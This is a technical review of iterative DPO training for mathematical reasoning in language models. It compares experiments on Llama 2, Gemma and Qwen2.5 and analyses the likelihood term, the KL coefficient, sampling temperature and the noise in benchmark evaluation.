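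The study also helps answer a question Pang and colleagues left open, whether repeated imitation would catch up with preference training. Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds of RAFT, which trains only on correct solutions. Gemma finished at 79.2% on GSM8K and 47.3% on MATH, below its scores after one round of preference training. Imitation had less room to improve the model here, since the starting model had already learned from half a million correct solutions, but the rejected solutions were evidently still useful.

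### New problems in every round

Each round used a different random third of the 60,000 training problems, which could matter for two reasons. A model trained on the same problems again already solves many of them, so it makes fewer distinct mistakes. It may also have memorized some answers, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. New problems should reduce both effects. Pang and colleagues suspected that reusing problems was the main cause of their plateau.

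However, the problems in later rounds were only partly new. Xiong and colleagues took them from collections that expand the roughly 15,000 training problems of GSM8K and MATH by rewording them, composing related ones or reversing them. A reversed version of Natalia's problem, for example, would give the total of 72 clips and ask how many she sold in April. Each original had about four versions on average, so a random split must often have put versions of the same problem in different rounds. The fine-tuning before the first round had also covered the original problems. Xiong and colleagues think this overlap explains why the best model within a round usually appeared after only 150 to 600 updates, or about 5,000 to 19,000 pairs.

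No run in the study reuses one part of the problem set for all three rounds, so the study can't show how much the new problems contributed. The comparison with Llama 2 can't show it either, because the two experiments also differ in the model, the interpreter, the earlier fine-tuning, the number of pairs per problem and the source of the solutions.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of repeating problems more directly, using online reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on mathematics problems, holding the total amount of training constant while varying how often each problem recurred. Some runs used many problems once, and others cycled through a small subset. Repeating problems up to 25 times did not significantly reduce accuracy on held-out problems, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting.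 Three or four rounds on the same problems look harmless by this standard. But GRPO samples new solutions from an up-to-date model at each repetition, while a round of DPO trains on a fixed batch, so the result weakens Pang and colleagues' explanation without refuting it.

### The reference model and the KL coefficient

Xiong and colleagues repeated Gemma's three rounds, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The standard version replaces the reference model each round and takes 10 of the 30 solutions from the previous round's model.

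| Version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Standard version | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Reference model fixed | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Solutions from the current model only | 83.1% | 49.5% |
| 12 solutions per problem | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| 6 solutions per problem | 82.0% | 49.2% |

Keeping the reference model fixed had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. Both versions use the starting model as the reference in the first round, so they differ only from the second round on. The standard version reached 81.5% on GSM8K and 49.1% on MATH after the first round. If the fixed version did about as well then, it gained nothing from the next two rounds and may have declined slightly.

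Xiong and colleagues suspect that accurate marking explains the gap. A learned judge for chat makes errors that a model can exploit if it moves far from its starting point, which is a reason to keep the model close. An answer check makes fewer errors, so the model can safely move further. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of replacing the reference from the effect of the extra movement this allows. In the idealized case, three rounds with replacement permit as much movement as a fixed reference with $\beta$ divided by three, so a fixed reference with a smaller $\beta$ might have closed part of the gap.

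The KL coefficient $\beta$ controls how far the model moves within a round. Xiong and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, replacing the reference model each round. With 0.01, the weakest constraint, the model improved most in the first round but stalled later. With 0.5, the strongest, its gains were smaller, and with 0.1 it finished highest.

The loss suggests why a $\beta$ of 0.01 brings faster improvement at first but an earlier plateau. Once a right solution has gained 20 in log-probability relative to its wrong partner, the pair's weight in the next update is only 0.12 at a $\beta$ of 0.1. At 0.01 it is still 0.45, so training keeps pushing the two apart. The model improves quickly, but its solutions become less varied, and the next round trains on solutions it generates. Xiong and colleagues therefore describe the choice of $\beta$ as a balance between improvement within a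 round and the exploration that later rounds depend on. Tuning $\beta$ on the first round alone would have selected 0.01 and led to the early plateau. Pang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ in the first round and kept that value, which could partly explain why their results flattened.

### The variety and number of solutions

Uniform solutions are a particular problem for DPO because it learns from contrasts, so Xiong and colleagues took a third of the solutions from the previous round's model. The first round had no previous model, so they used a version of the starting model fine-tuned for one pass instead of three.

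When all 30 solutions came from the current model, accuracy on MATH stopped improving in the third round and ended 1.7 points lower, a difference slightly larger than sampling error. The 0.8-point loss on GSM8K could be chance. Gemma's unusually good third round on MATH seems to have depended on the older model's solutions. The run without them also received new problems each round, so new problems alone were not enough to keep MATH accuracy rising. However, each version ran only once, and a different random seed might change the result by 1.7 points.

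Generating more solutions per problem also helps because hard problems need more attempts before a correct solution turns up. In the first round, 6 solutions per problem covered 60% of the problems, 12 covered 83% and 30 covered 92.5%. At one pair per problem, a batch of 20,000 problems would yield up to 12,000, 16,600 and 18,500 pairs, respectively.

Sampling 12 solutions instead of 6 raised final accuracy by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. Increasing the number from 12 to 30 added 0.4 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH, though sampling took two and a half times as much computation. The problems that only the larger sample reached were presumably the hardest, and including them made no measurable difference. In slides about the study, Xiong and colleagues say that DPO's best model appears after about 30,000 to 50,000 samples, and they suggest improving the data instead of adding more.

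### Better odds on problems within reach

Training could raise greedy accuracy by letting the model solve new problems, or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. Pass@n, the share of problems with at least one right answer in n attempts, helps separate the two explanations. Xiong and colleagues measured it before and after training, sampling solutions at a temperature of 0.7. Training raised pass@n only when n was small. Above 16 attempts, the models from before and after training scored nearly the same on both benchmarks.

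If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 30% to 60%, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts hardly improves, because that was already 99.7%. A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to pass@1 or pass@16 before training, and would raise pass@16 only if the model learned to solve it at least occasionally. Since pass@n barely changed at large n, the model can have become able to solve few new problems, unless it lost the ability to solve about as many others. MATH gives stronger evidence than GSM8K, because a model that solves most GSM8K problems on the first attempt has little room to improve its pass@16.

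Xiong and colleagues conclude that preference training draws out knowledge the model gained in pretraining and fine-tuning but adds none, though other researchers dispute this for reinforcement learning in general. Their conclusion implies that the final score should depend heavily on the starting model, and their results with shorter fine-tuning are consistent with this. Gemma scored 41.1%, 44.0% and 46.1% on MATH after one, two and three passes of fine-tuning. Preference training raised these scores to 46.7%, 49.8% and 51.2%, gains of 5.1 to 5.8 points, so the versions that started higher kept almost all of their lead.

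Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with the Gemma study's, later found the same dependence when they applied iterative DPO with an answer check to a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to RLHFlow's *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, the page for the released model, DPO directly from the base model raised accuracy on MATH500 from 52.4% to 76.8%. Fine-tuning alone reached 73.2%, and DPO after fine-tuning reached 84.4%. DPO added 11.2 points to the fine-tuned model and 24.4 to the base model, but the fine-tuned model still finished 7.6 points higher.

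## Adding a likelihood term to the loss: when it helps and when it hurts

Pang and colleagues considered the NLL term crucial to their results on Llama 2, but Xiong and colleagues left it out because it lowered Gemma's scores. The term may affect the plateau as well as the size of the gains, because faster improvement in one round may leave less to gain in the next.

### The combined loss

Pang and colleagues add the term to the DPO loss of every pair:

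$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log p(y_w)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution, so the added term is the average negative log-probability per token, which SFT also minimizes. The constant $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. They tried values of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the first GSM8K round, then used 1 in all their experiments.

Suppose the model starts with a log-probability of −100 for both solutions in a pair, and training moves the chosen solution to −110 and the rejected one to −140. The gap is now 30, which a $\beta$ of 0.1 scales to 3, and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. Yet the correct solution has become about 22,000 times less likely. If it is 100 tokens long, the NLL term rises from 1.00 to 1.10. The combined loss still falls, from 1.69 to 1.15, so adding the NLL term doesn't rule out this outcome. But a model that reached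 the same gap by moving the chosen solution to −90 and the rejected one to −120 would have a combined loss of 0.95. The DPO loss is the same for both models, but the NLL term is lower for the one that made the correct solution more likely.

The term also changes which part of the loss drives training as a round goes on. Each update moves the model in the direction

$$\Big(\beta w + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\Big)\nabla \log p(y_w) \;-\; \beta w\,\nabla \log p(y_l),$$

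where $w$ is DPO's weight for the pair, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model separates the two solutions. In the example, $\beta w$ is 0.05 at the start and the term adds 0.01, a fifth as much. Once the scaled gap reaches 3, $\beta w$ is down to about 0.005, and the term pushes the chosen solution up twice as hard as DPO does. Late in a round, training on well-separated pairs is therefore mostly imitation.

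Dividing the likelihood term by length keeps long solutions from dominating, but it gives each token of a short solution more weight (0.02 in a 50-token solution against 0.0025 in a 400-token one). Lanchantin and colleagues observed that the term can therefore raise the probability of short responses more than that of long ones. The number of pairs also matters, because with ten pairs per GSM8K problem, the term counts the human-written solution ten times for a problem that Llama 2 never solved.

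### How DPO can make right solutions less likely

A toy case from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, shows where the lost probability can go. A model can give only three responses, a, b and c, whose true values are 1, 0.5 and 0. It starts with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The training data consist of one pair, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is then

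$$\log\!\big(1 + (p(b)/p(a))^{\beta}\big),$$

which reaches its minimum when $p(b)$ is zero, whatever the value of $p(a)$, as long as it isn't zero too. Training could end with half the probability on a and half on c. The average value of the model's responses would fall from 0.675 to 0.5, even though the model had learned the pair perfectly. With the NLL term, the minimum puts all the probability on a.

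In mathematics, c stands for every solution that no pair covers, including mistakes that the model rarely made when it wrote the batch.

The toy case shows only that the DPO loss allows the chosen solution's probability to fall, but Xiong and colleagues explain why a fall is likely. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so the rejected solution's share of the update grows as its probability shrinks. Training then mainly lowers the rejected solution's probability, and the chosen solution's probability stops rising. Right and wrong solutions to the same problem also share much of their text, so lowering the probability of the wrong one presumably lowers that of the right one too. Xiong and colleagues expect a smaller effect when the pairs come from the current model, which gives both solutions a fairly high probability at first,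 and when a small learning rate keeps the model from changing much.

Liu and colleagues point out that the likelihood term changes the direction of the update for a pair, while $\beta$ changes only its size. Raising $\beta$, which already limits how far DPO moves the model, therefore can't replace the term.

### One round on Llama 2 with and without the term

Pang and colleagues tested the likelihood term by repeating the first round without it on the same pairs. They also tried starting DPO from the model trained with SFT on the chosen solutions.

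| First-round training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
| DPO alone | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| SFT, then DPO alone | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| SFT, then DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% | – | – |

The likelihood term added 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, far more than sampling error would explain. It added 2.0 points on ARC-Challenge, just short of the 2.2 needed for significance. DPO alone did worse than simple imitation on both mathematics sets and brought no improvement on MATH.

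On all three test sets, the combined loss gained about as much as the sum of the gains from SFT and DPO alone. On GSM8K, SFT added 9.6 points and DPO added 6.2, a sum of 15.8, while the combined loss added 17.5. On ARC-Challenge, the sum and the combined gain were both 7.0 points. On MATH, the sum was 4.2 points and the combined gain was 5.2, most of which imitation alone could account for.

On the mathematics sets, the gains from the likelihood and DPO terms added up only when the model trained on both at once. Running DPO alone after SFT lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on MATH, where the model ended up worse than before any training. With the likelihood term included, GSM8K accuracy was 73.1% whether or not the model had gone through SFT first. At least with these settings, SFT before DPO was therefore not a substitute for including the likelihood term during DPO.

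Pang and colleagues suggest that falling probabilities may explain the difference. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under DPO alone, especially when training began from the SFT model, and more likely when the likelihood term was added. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened in all four runs, whether accuracy ended at 73.1% or 60.3%, so a widening gap does not reliably indicate better reasoning.

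This explanation fits MATH and ARC-Challenge less well. Under DPO alone, the chosen solutions became very slightly more likely on both sets, yet accuracy stayed flat on MATH and rose by five points on ARC-Challenge. On GSM8K, where the chosen solutions became less likely, accuracy rose by six points. Falling probabilities may account for some of the shortfall on GSM8K, but they can't explain why DPO alone didn't improve accuracy on MATH.

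### Three rounds on Gemma with and without the term

Xiong and colleagues added the term to their procedure in two experiments. One started from the fully fine-tuned Gemma model and ran for three rounds. The other started from a version fine-tuned for only 100 updates, enough for it to learn to use Python, and ran for one round.

| Gemma's fine-tuning before DPO | Test set | Start | DPO alone | DPO with the NLL term |
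|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, then three rounds | GSM8K | 77.5% | 83.9% | 81.7% |
| | MATH | 46.1% | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| 100 updates, then one round | GSM8K | 50.8% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| | MATH | 23.7% | 27.9% | 30.1% |

All four differences exceed sampling error, though the two drops do so only narrowly, and each version was run once. With the term, the fully fine-tuned model's results peaked in the second round. The scores with the term are close to the 81.5% and 49.1% that DPO alone reached after one round.

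Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to the model concentrating its probability on a narrower range of solutions, which left it less to learn from in the next round. After 200 updates of the third round, the average log-probabilities were −126 for chosen and −222 for rejected solutions with the likelihood term, and −166 and −350 without it. The term thus made both kinds of solution more likely and roughly halved the gap between them, from 184 to 96. The explanation is plausible because each problem contributed a single chosen solution per round, so the term pushed the model towards one way of solving it. The final MATH score also matches that of the run that sampled only from the current model, which stalled in the third round too.

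The log-probabilities are weak evidence for this explanation, because they would look much the same if the term had only served its purpose of stopping DPO from making both the chosen and rejected solutions unlikely. Counting distinct solutions would measure variety directly, but Xiong and colleagues don't report that count for the two runs.

They also describe their pattern as consistent with the Llama 2 results, where, they write, the term increased the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected solutions. But in Pang and colleagues' Llama 2 curves, training with the term made chosen solutions more likely and rejected ones less likely. Both rose only under SFT. The measurements can still be compatible, because the Gemma figures compare two runs at one moment, while the Llama 2 curves follow each run over time. A rejected solution can lose probability during a round and still end up more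 likely than it would have been without the term. Even so, the Llama 2 curves don't show both probabilities rising with the term, so they don't support the idea that the term narrows the model's output.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the likelihood term helps when the starting model is badly underfitted, meaning it has not yet learned what it can from imitation. The size of the effect fits this explanation well. In the table below, the Llama 2 figures cover one round and the Gemma figures cover three.

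| Starting model and test set | Points gained by imitation alone | Points gained by adding the term to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Llama 2, MATH | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2, ARC-Challenge | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma after full fine-tuning, GSM8K | 1.7 | −2.2 |
| Gemma after full fine-tuning, MATH | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The likelihood term helped most when the model had the most to gain from imitation. Llama 2 counts against this explanation because it still needed the term after SFT on its chosen solutions. But that fine-tuning was light compared with Gemma's, which used half a million solutions from a larger model, and it left Llama 2 at 65.2% on GSM8K, well below Gemma's 77.5%.

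The comparisons also differ in the number of rounds, since all the evidence for the term comes from first rounds and the evidence against it comes from three-round runs. If imitation brings quick progress but reduces the variety of the model's outputs, the term could help in the first round and hurt by the third, whatever the starting model. Xiong and colleagues give no first-round score for the fully fine-tuned model with the term, and they stopped the lightly fine-tuned one after a single round. Pang and colleagues kept the term in all four rounds and didn't try dropping it after the first. The term may therefore be part of why their results leveled off, even though it produced much of the initial gain.

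#### The learning rate

DPO alone might also fail because training moves the model too fast. In preliminary experiments, Xiong and colleagues saw Gemma's reasoning collapse within a few updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while $2\times10^{-7}$ and $4\times10^{-7}$ gave steady improvement. Pang and colleagues used $7\times10^{-7}$, between the stable rates and the one that caused collapse, and trained for much longer on each batch. The learning rate times the number of updates, a crude measure of how far the model moves, is 0.0035 for their longest permitted round. For Gemma, whose best models appeared within 600 updates, it is at most 0.00024, about a fifteenth as much.

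Under such conditions, the likelihood term could have stabilized training in a way that a run with a lower learning rate wouldn't need. Pang and colleagues describe tuning $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but mention no separate tuning for DPO alone, so a lower learning rate might have closed part of the 11-point gap on GSM8K. However, the two models differ tenfold in size, and a learning rate that is too high for one may suit the other.

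Other settings besides the learning rate also determine how far an update moves the model. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B at $10^{-6}$, the rate at which Gemma collapsed, and DPO worked well without the likelihood term. Their optimizer, Adam, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which makes all updates similarly large, even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. A small constant in the denominator, epsilon, limits this effect. They raised epsilon from the $10^{-8}$ they used for chat to $10^{-4}$ and found that larger values made sudden collapses less common. Convergence became slower, which a higher learning rate can offset.

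The learning rate can't fully explain when the likelihood term helps. The lightly fine-tuned Gemma gained from the term even though DPO alone was already improving the model by 7.0 points on GSM8K and 4.2 on MATH, with no sign of collapse.

#### A guard against over-optimization

Liu and colleagues give the term a theoretical justification. Over-optimization means that training keeps raising a learned reward while the true quality of the responses falls. It happens because a finite set of pairs says little about responses unlike those in it, and the learned reward for such responses can be far too high. Their remedy is to look for the model that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the pairs:

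$$\max_p \min_r \; \eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(y_w)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big) + L(r)$$

Here $L(r)$ measures how badly the reward $r$ fits the pairs, KL is the divergence from the reference model, and $\eta$ sets the degree of caution. The chosen responses are a baseline because the pairs show only differences in reward.

Under certain regularity conditions, swapping the maximum and the minimum leaves the solution unchanged. For a given reward, the best model then has the same exact form as in the derivation of DPO, and its expected reward minus the penalty equals $\beta \log Z$. The reward of a chosen response is $\beta \log (p(y_w)/q(y_w)) + \beta \log Z$. Subtracting one from the other removes $Z$ and leaves $-\beta \log p(y_w)$ plus a constant. Since $L(r)$ turns into the DPO loss, the whole problem reduces to minimizing

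$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta \log p(y_w),$$

averaged over the pairs. This is DPO with an NLL term, apart from the division by length. The theory sets $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pairs, because more data leave less uncertainty to guard against.

Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments concern chat models. They also trained a Gemma chat model with a length-normalized version at a weight of 0.2, using one fixed set of preferences and no further rounds. It did at least as well as DPO alone on GSM8K, ARC and a programming test.

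The likelihood term can still be useful when an answer check can mark any solution, because training uses the check only to build the pairs. During the round, the model can shift probability to bad solutions that no pair covers, as in the toy case, and the check can't catch them until the next round's sampling. More frequent sampling should therefore reduce the need for the term, and too much caution could hold back a model whose pairs are already reliable. Xiong and colleagues also interpret the term as a form of caution and think this explains Gemma's lower scores.

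Lanchantin and colleagues' results fit this prediction. They added the term with a weight of 1 to DPO runs that refreshed the sampling model after every update or every few updates. This didn't improve the share of correct answers on held-out problems. It also didn't improve the entropy of the model's output, a measure of variety, which fell sharply even without the term. The chosen solutions hadn't become much less likely without the term, so it had little to correct.

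This null result doesn't settle which explanation is right. Llama 3.1 8B had already gone through extensive instruction training, so it was hardly underfitted, and if the starting model is what matters, the term should have no effect here either. The Gemma results still favour the starting-model explanation, because the term helped the lightly fine-tuned version and later hurt the fully fine-tuned version under the same procedure. A first-round score for the fully fine-tuned Gemma with the term would show whether the starting model or the number of rounds was responsible.

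### Imitation as a separate step

*Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) runs DPO and imitation one after the other rather than combining them in one loss. Its procedure, R3, trains mainly on 700 arithmetic problems, such as −(−(50 + 92) × 47 − 30) + 4 − 2. The model writes one solution. If the answer or the format is wrong, a much stronger teacher model, either Amazon Nova Premier or DeepSeek-R1, lists the errors and rewrites the solution. A correct rewrite becomes the chosen response and the model's own attempt the rejected one. After a DPO update the model tries again, and the cycle repeats until it succeeds or reaches a limit. SFT then trains the model on the teacher's last successful rewrite and the model's own correct solution. Because an "iteration" in R3 concerns one problem, its results don't show how gains shrink over passes through a whole training set.

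Pang and colleagues noted that the NLL term might be unnecessary when the solutions come from another model. R3 partly tests that case, because every chosen response comes from the teacher. With Nova Premier as the teacher, Wang and colleagues compared the full procedure with versions that used only DPO or only SFT.

| Starting model and test set | Start | DPO only | SFT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
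| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 83.1% | 87.5% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 62.4% | 66.2% | 65.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 48.6% | 81.4% | 80.4% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 6.0% | 65.2% | 70.4% | 71.6% |

For the general model, Qwen2.5-7B, adding SFT to DPO made no detectable difference on GSM8K or MATH500; the 2.6-point drop on MATH500 is well within sampling error. For the mathematics model, adding SFT raised scores by 8.7 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH500. Before training, that model often ignored the required answer format, which explains its starting score of 6.0% on MATH500. Models learn a format easily by imitation. The contrast again suggests that imitation helps most when the starting model lacks something it can copy.

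Scores on a smaller test are harder to interpret. On AMC 2023, a set of about 40 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@10 fell from 77.5% to 42.5% after DPO only and to 45.0% after SFT only, but only to 75.0% after both. It isn't clear why combining the two steps avoided most of the harm that each did alone. The steps also differed greatly in strength, since SFT on the last successful rewrite used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a hundred times that of DPO.

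R3's gains don't measure how much a model improves by learning from its own solutions, because the teacher supplied much of what the model learned. To measure the teacher's contribution, Wang and colleagues had the teacher, Nova Premier, solve the same 700 problems and ran SFT on those solutions, without DPO or rewriting. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 90.5% on GSM8K, slightly above R3's 90.1%, so copying the teacher was enough to produce the whole gain there. On MATH500 it reached 58.6%, 13 points below R3.

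## Qwen2.5 7B over three and seven rounds

None of the experiments so far ran for more than four rounds, and the longest ended once its gain was within sampling error. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran seven rounds and tested whether more varied solutions could raise accuracy again after it stopped rising. They also ran three rounds on a related model, grading its solutions with a judge model that they retrained each round.

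### Seven rounds with an answer check

The longer experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's base model for mathematics. Tu and colleagues took 8,000 training problems from the three hardest levels of MATH, checked the model's answers, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The loss was DPO alone, without an NLL term.

They skipped SFT because a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer already worked well for Qwen models. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, that prompt raised average accuracy on four test sets from 16.9% to 56.7%. SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, lowered it to 45.7%.

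In the first three rounds, the model generated its training solutions at a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy had nearly stopped rising by the end of round three, so Tu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.0 for rounds four and five and 1.2 for round six. For comparison, they also ran the later rounds at 0.7. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding, averaged over five test sets.

| Round | Temperature fixed at 0.7 | Rising temperature | Difference |
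|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 32.0% | 32.0% | |
| 3 | 44.5% | 44.5% | |
| 4 | 44.6% | 44.7% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 44.3% | 46.5% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 46.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 2.1 |

The first three rounds added 12.5 points, about 4 per round. At a fixed temperature, rounds four and five added nothing, and the model finished round seven 1.0 point above its round-three score. With a rising temperature, it finished 3.1 points above that score, after peaking at 3.7 points above it.

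A higher temperature can help by producing more usable pairs. Suppose a model solves a problem 97% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. Eight attempts then have a 22% chance of including a mistake, so the problem usually yields no pair. If a higher temperature cuts the success rate to 90%, that chance rises to 57%. On hard problems, more varied attempts may also produce a correct solution that the model would otherwise rarely write.

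If the difference is real, the stall came partly from the solutions the model was training on, and the model could still learn from the same 8,000 problems. Better exploration only partly reversed the stall. Even at the peak, the three later rounds had added less than a third as much as the first three, and both runs' scores fell in round seven.

The timing fits the explanation only loosely. Almost all of the advantage appeared in the second round at temperature 1.0 rather than the first, and raising the temperature to 1.2 didn't widen it. From round five onwards, the two runs' scores rose and fell together. The fixed-temperature run also gained 1.9 points in round six without any change in sampling, so either it had not fully stalled or the scores are too noisy to tell.

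Training barely changed the model's reasoning style. Its solutions stayed about the same length, and phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate" were already common in the base model. Tu and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens existing self-checking behaviors without creating new ones.

### Seventy problems and the five-test average

The average gives each test set the same weight, so one more correct answer raises it more on a smaller set. The increase is 0.67 points on AIME24, which has 30 competition problems, 0.5 on AMC23, which has 40, and 0.04 on MATH500. The table compares Tu and colleagues' scores for the starting model and the round-six model with those in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), for which Liu, Wang and colleagues evaluated competing models themselves, using released weights or retraining from the official code.

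| Test set | Problems | Start | Round six | Start, second evaluation | Round six, second evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 64.8% | 74.8% | 66.2% | 76.0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 15.4% | 35.3% | 10.7% | 30.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 25.6% | 36.9% | 24.1% | 38.2% |
| AMC23 | 40 | 37.5% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| AIME24 | 30 | 16.7% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Average | | 32.0% | 48.2% | 34.4% | 46.9% |

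The total gain shrank from 16.2 points in the first evaluation to 12.5 in the second. All of the drop came from the two small sets, AMC23 and AIME24, where a net 15 problems had produced half of the original gain. On the three larger sets, the average gain was 13.7 points in the first evaluation and 14.7 in the second, so the improvement over the starting model is solid.

For the round-six model, the standard error of the five-test average is about 2.3 points, and the 70 problems in the small test sets account for nearly 90% of the variance. By Wang's rule of thumb, a difference between two rounds would have to exceed about 4.6 points to be significant. The 3.7-point gain from round three to round six is too small, although it would be significant if the two models' results had a correlation of about 0.67, which is possible for versions of one model. The two-point advantage of rising temperature,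 which three AIME24 problems are enough to produce, would require a correlation of about 0.9.

The difference lasts for three rounds, but this is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Each round starts from the previous round's model, so a lucky fifth round would carry over into the sixth and seventh. Repeating both runs with several seeds would show whether the temperature caused the difference, but Tu and colleagues don't describe doing this.

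They also don't mention using held-out problems to choose the final model. Round six has the highest test average in both runs, but picking a round by its test score favours one that happened to do well on those problems, so the 48.2% is probably a little high. Round seven's 47.6% suggests the bias is small compared with the sampling error.

Greedy decoding also removes the noise that comes from sampling with different random seeds. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME24 and 13 on AMC23 across 20 seeds at a temperature of 0.8. Greedy decoding doesn't remove differences between machines, though. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran models on five computing clusters, one model's AIME24 score changed by up to 8 points, which would shift a five-test average by 1.6. SunnyLin warns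 on the page for the released round-six model, *Qwen2.5-7B-DPO-VP*, that scores can differ slightly with the number of GPUs used for evaluation.

#### Resetting the weights

Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect instead that models stall because they overfit their earliest training data and then learn less from later data, a problem they call primacy bias. In a deliberately extreme test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 200 times on one small batch before giving it the rest of the data. It never caught up with a normally trained model in mathematics.

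Their remedy moves some weights partway back to their starting values during training. They combined it with DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, again using 8,000 problems. The five-test average rose from 34.4% to 42.1%, 46.2% and then 47.8% over three rounds, so the gains still shrank, from 7.7 points to 4.1 and then 1.6. The final score is close to the 46.9% they measured for Tu and colleagues' model after six rounds.

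The comparison doesn't show that resets prevent a plateau, because a learned judge chose the pairs, the loss included imitation, and the model trained on each batch three times per round. Any of these could have sped up learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison with Llama 3.2 3B, which they also trained for three ordinary rounds of DPO. It reached 41.9% on GSM8K and 36.1% on MATH with ordinary DPO, and 43.0% and 37.9% with the full method. This gain of one to two points is similar to the one Tu and colleagues got from temperature.

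### Three rounds with a retrained reward model

In their shorter experiment, Tu and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and scored solutions with a process reward model, which is trained to score every step. Each solution received the score of its worst step. They used the highest-scoring solution to each problem as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

Each round changes the kinds of mistakes the model makes, so a fixed judge may become less reliable. Tu and colleagues therefore updated the judge every round. The current model solved the MATH training problems, DeepSeek-V3 labelled the steps as right or wrong, and they trained the judge on those labels. Each round took about 7,500 queries to DeepSeek-V3. Answer checking also entered the process indirectly, because they used the reference answers to filter the labels for the first judges. They kept a solution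 with a right answer only if DeepSeek-V3 had found no faulty step, and a solution with a wrong answer only if it had found a faulty step.

| Test set and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, greedy | 64.2% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| MATH500, vote over 64 solutions | 78.4% | 81.4% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| GSM8K, greedy | 86.4% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| Gaokao 2023 (English), greedy | 55.6% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 62.6% |
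| Minerva Math, greedy | 20.6% | 26.5% | 28.7% | 34.2% |
| Average of the four greedy scores | 56.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 65.8% |

The smallest of these sets has 272 problems, so this average is much steadier than the five-test one. The smallest detectable gain under Wang's rule is about 2.1 points. The first round gained 6.0 points, well above that threshold. The second and third rounds gained 1.3 and 1.8 points, which exceed it only when combined. The third gain is larger than the second because of a jump on Minerva Math. Without that set, the average gains are 6.0, 1.0 and 0.6 points.

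On MATH500, the gap between the vote and the greedy answer narrowed from 14.2 points to 9.6, 7.6 and 6.0. After the first round, greedy accuracy rose by another 3.2 points while the vote stayed at about 81%. The later rounds therefore seem mainly to have made the model more likely to give, on its first try, the answer it already gave most often. For example, if 45% of the solutions to a problem are right and the wrong answers are scattered, the vote is right but a single attempt often fails. Raising that share to 80% would probably improve greedy accuracy without changing the vote. When the most common answer is wrong, making the model more consistent doesn't help.

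If majority-vote accuracy stays near 81%, this process can add at most about six more points to greedy accuracy, and any further gain has to come from changing which answer is most common. With Llama 2 on MATH, the vote's lead over greedy accuracy grew instead, but the vote had far more room to improve. On MATH500, the gains in both vote and greedy accuracy after round one are within sampling error, so the steady narrowing of the gap over three rounds is better evidence than the change at any single step.

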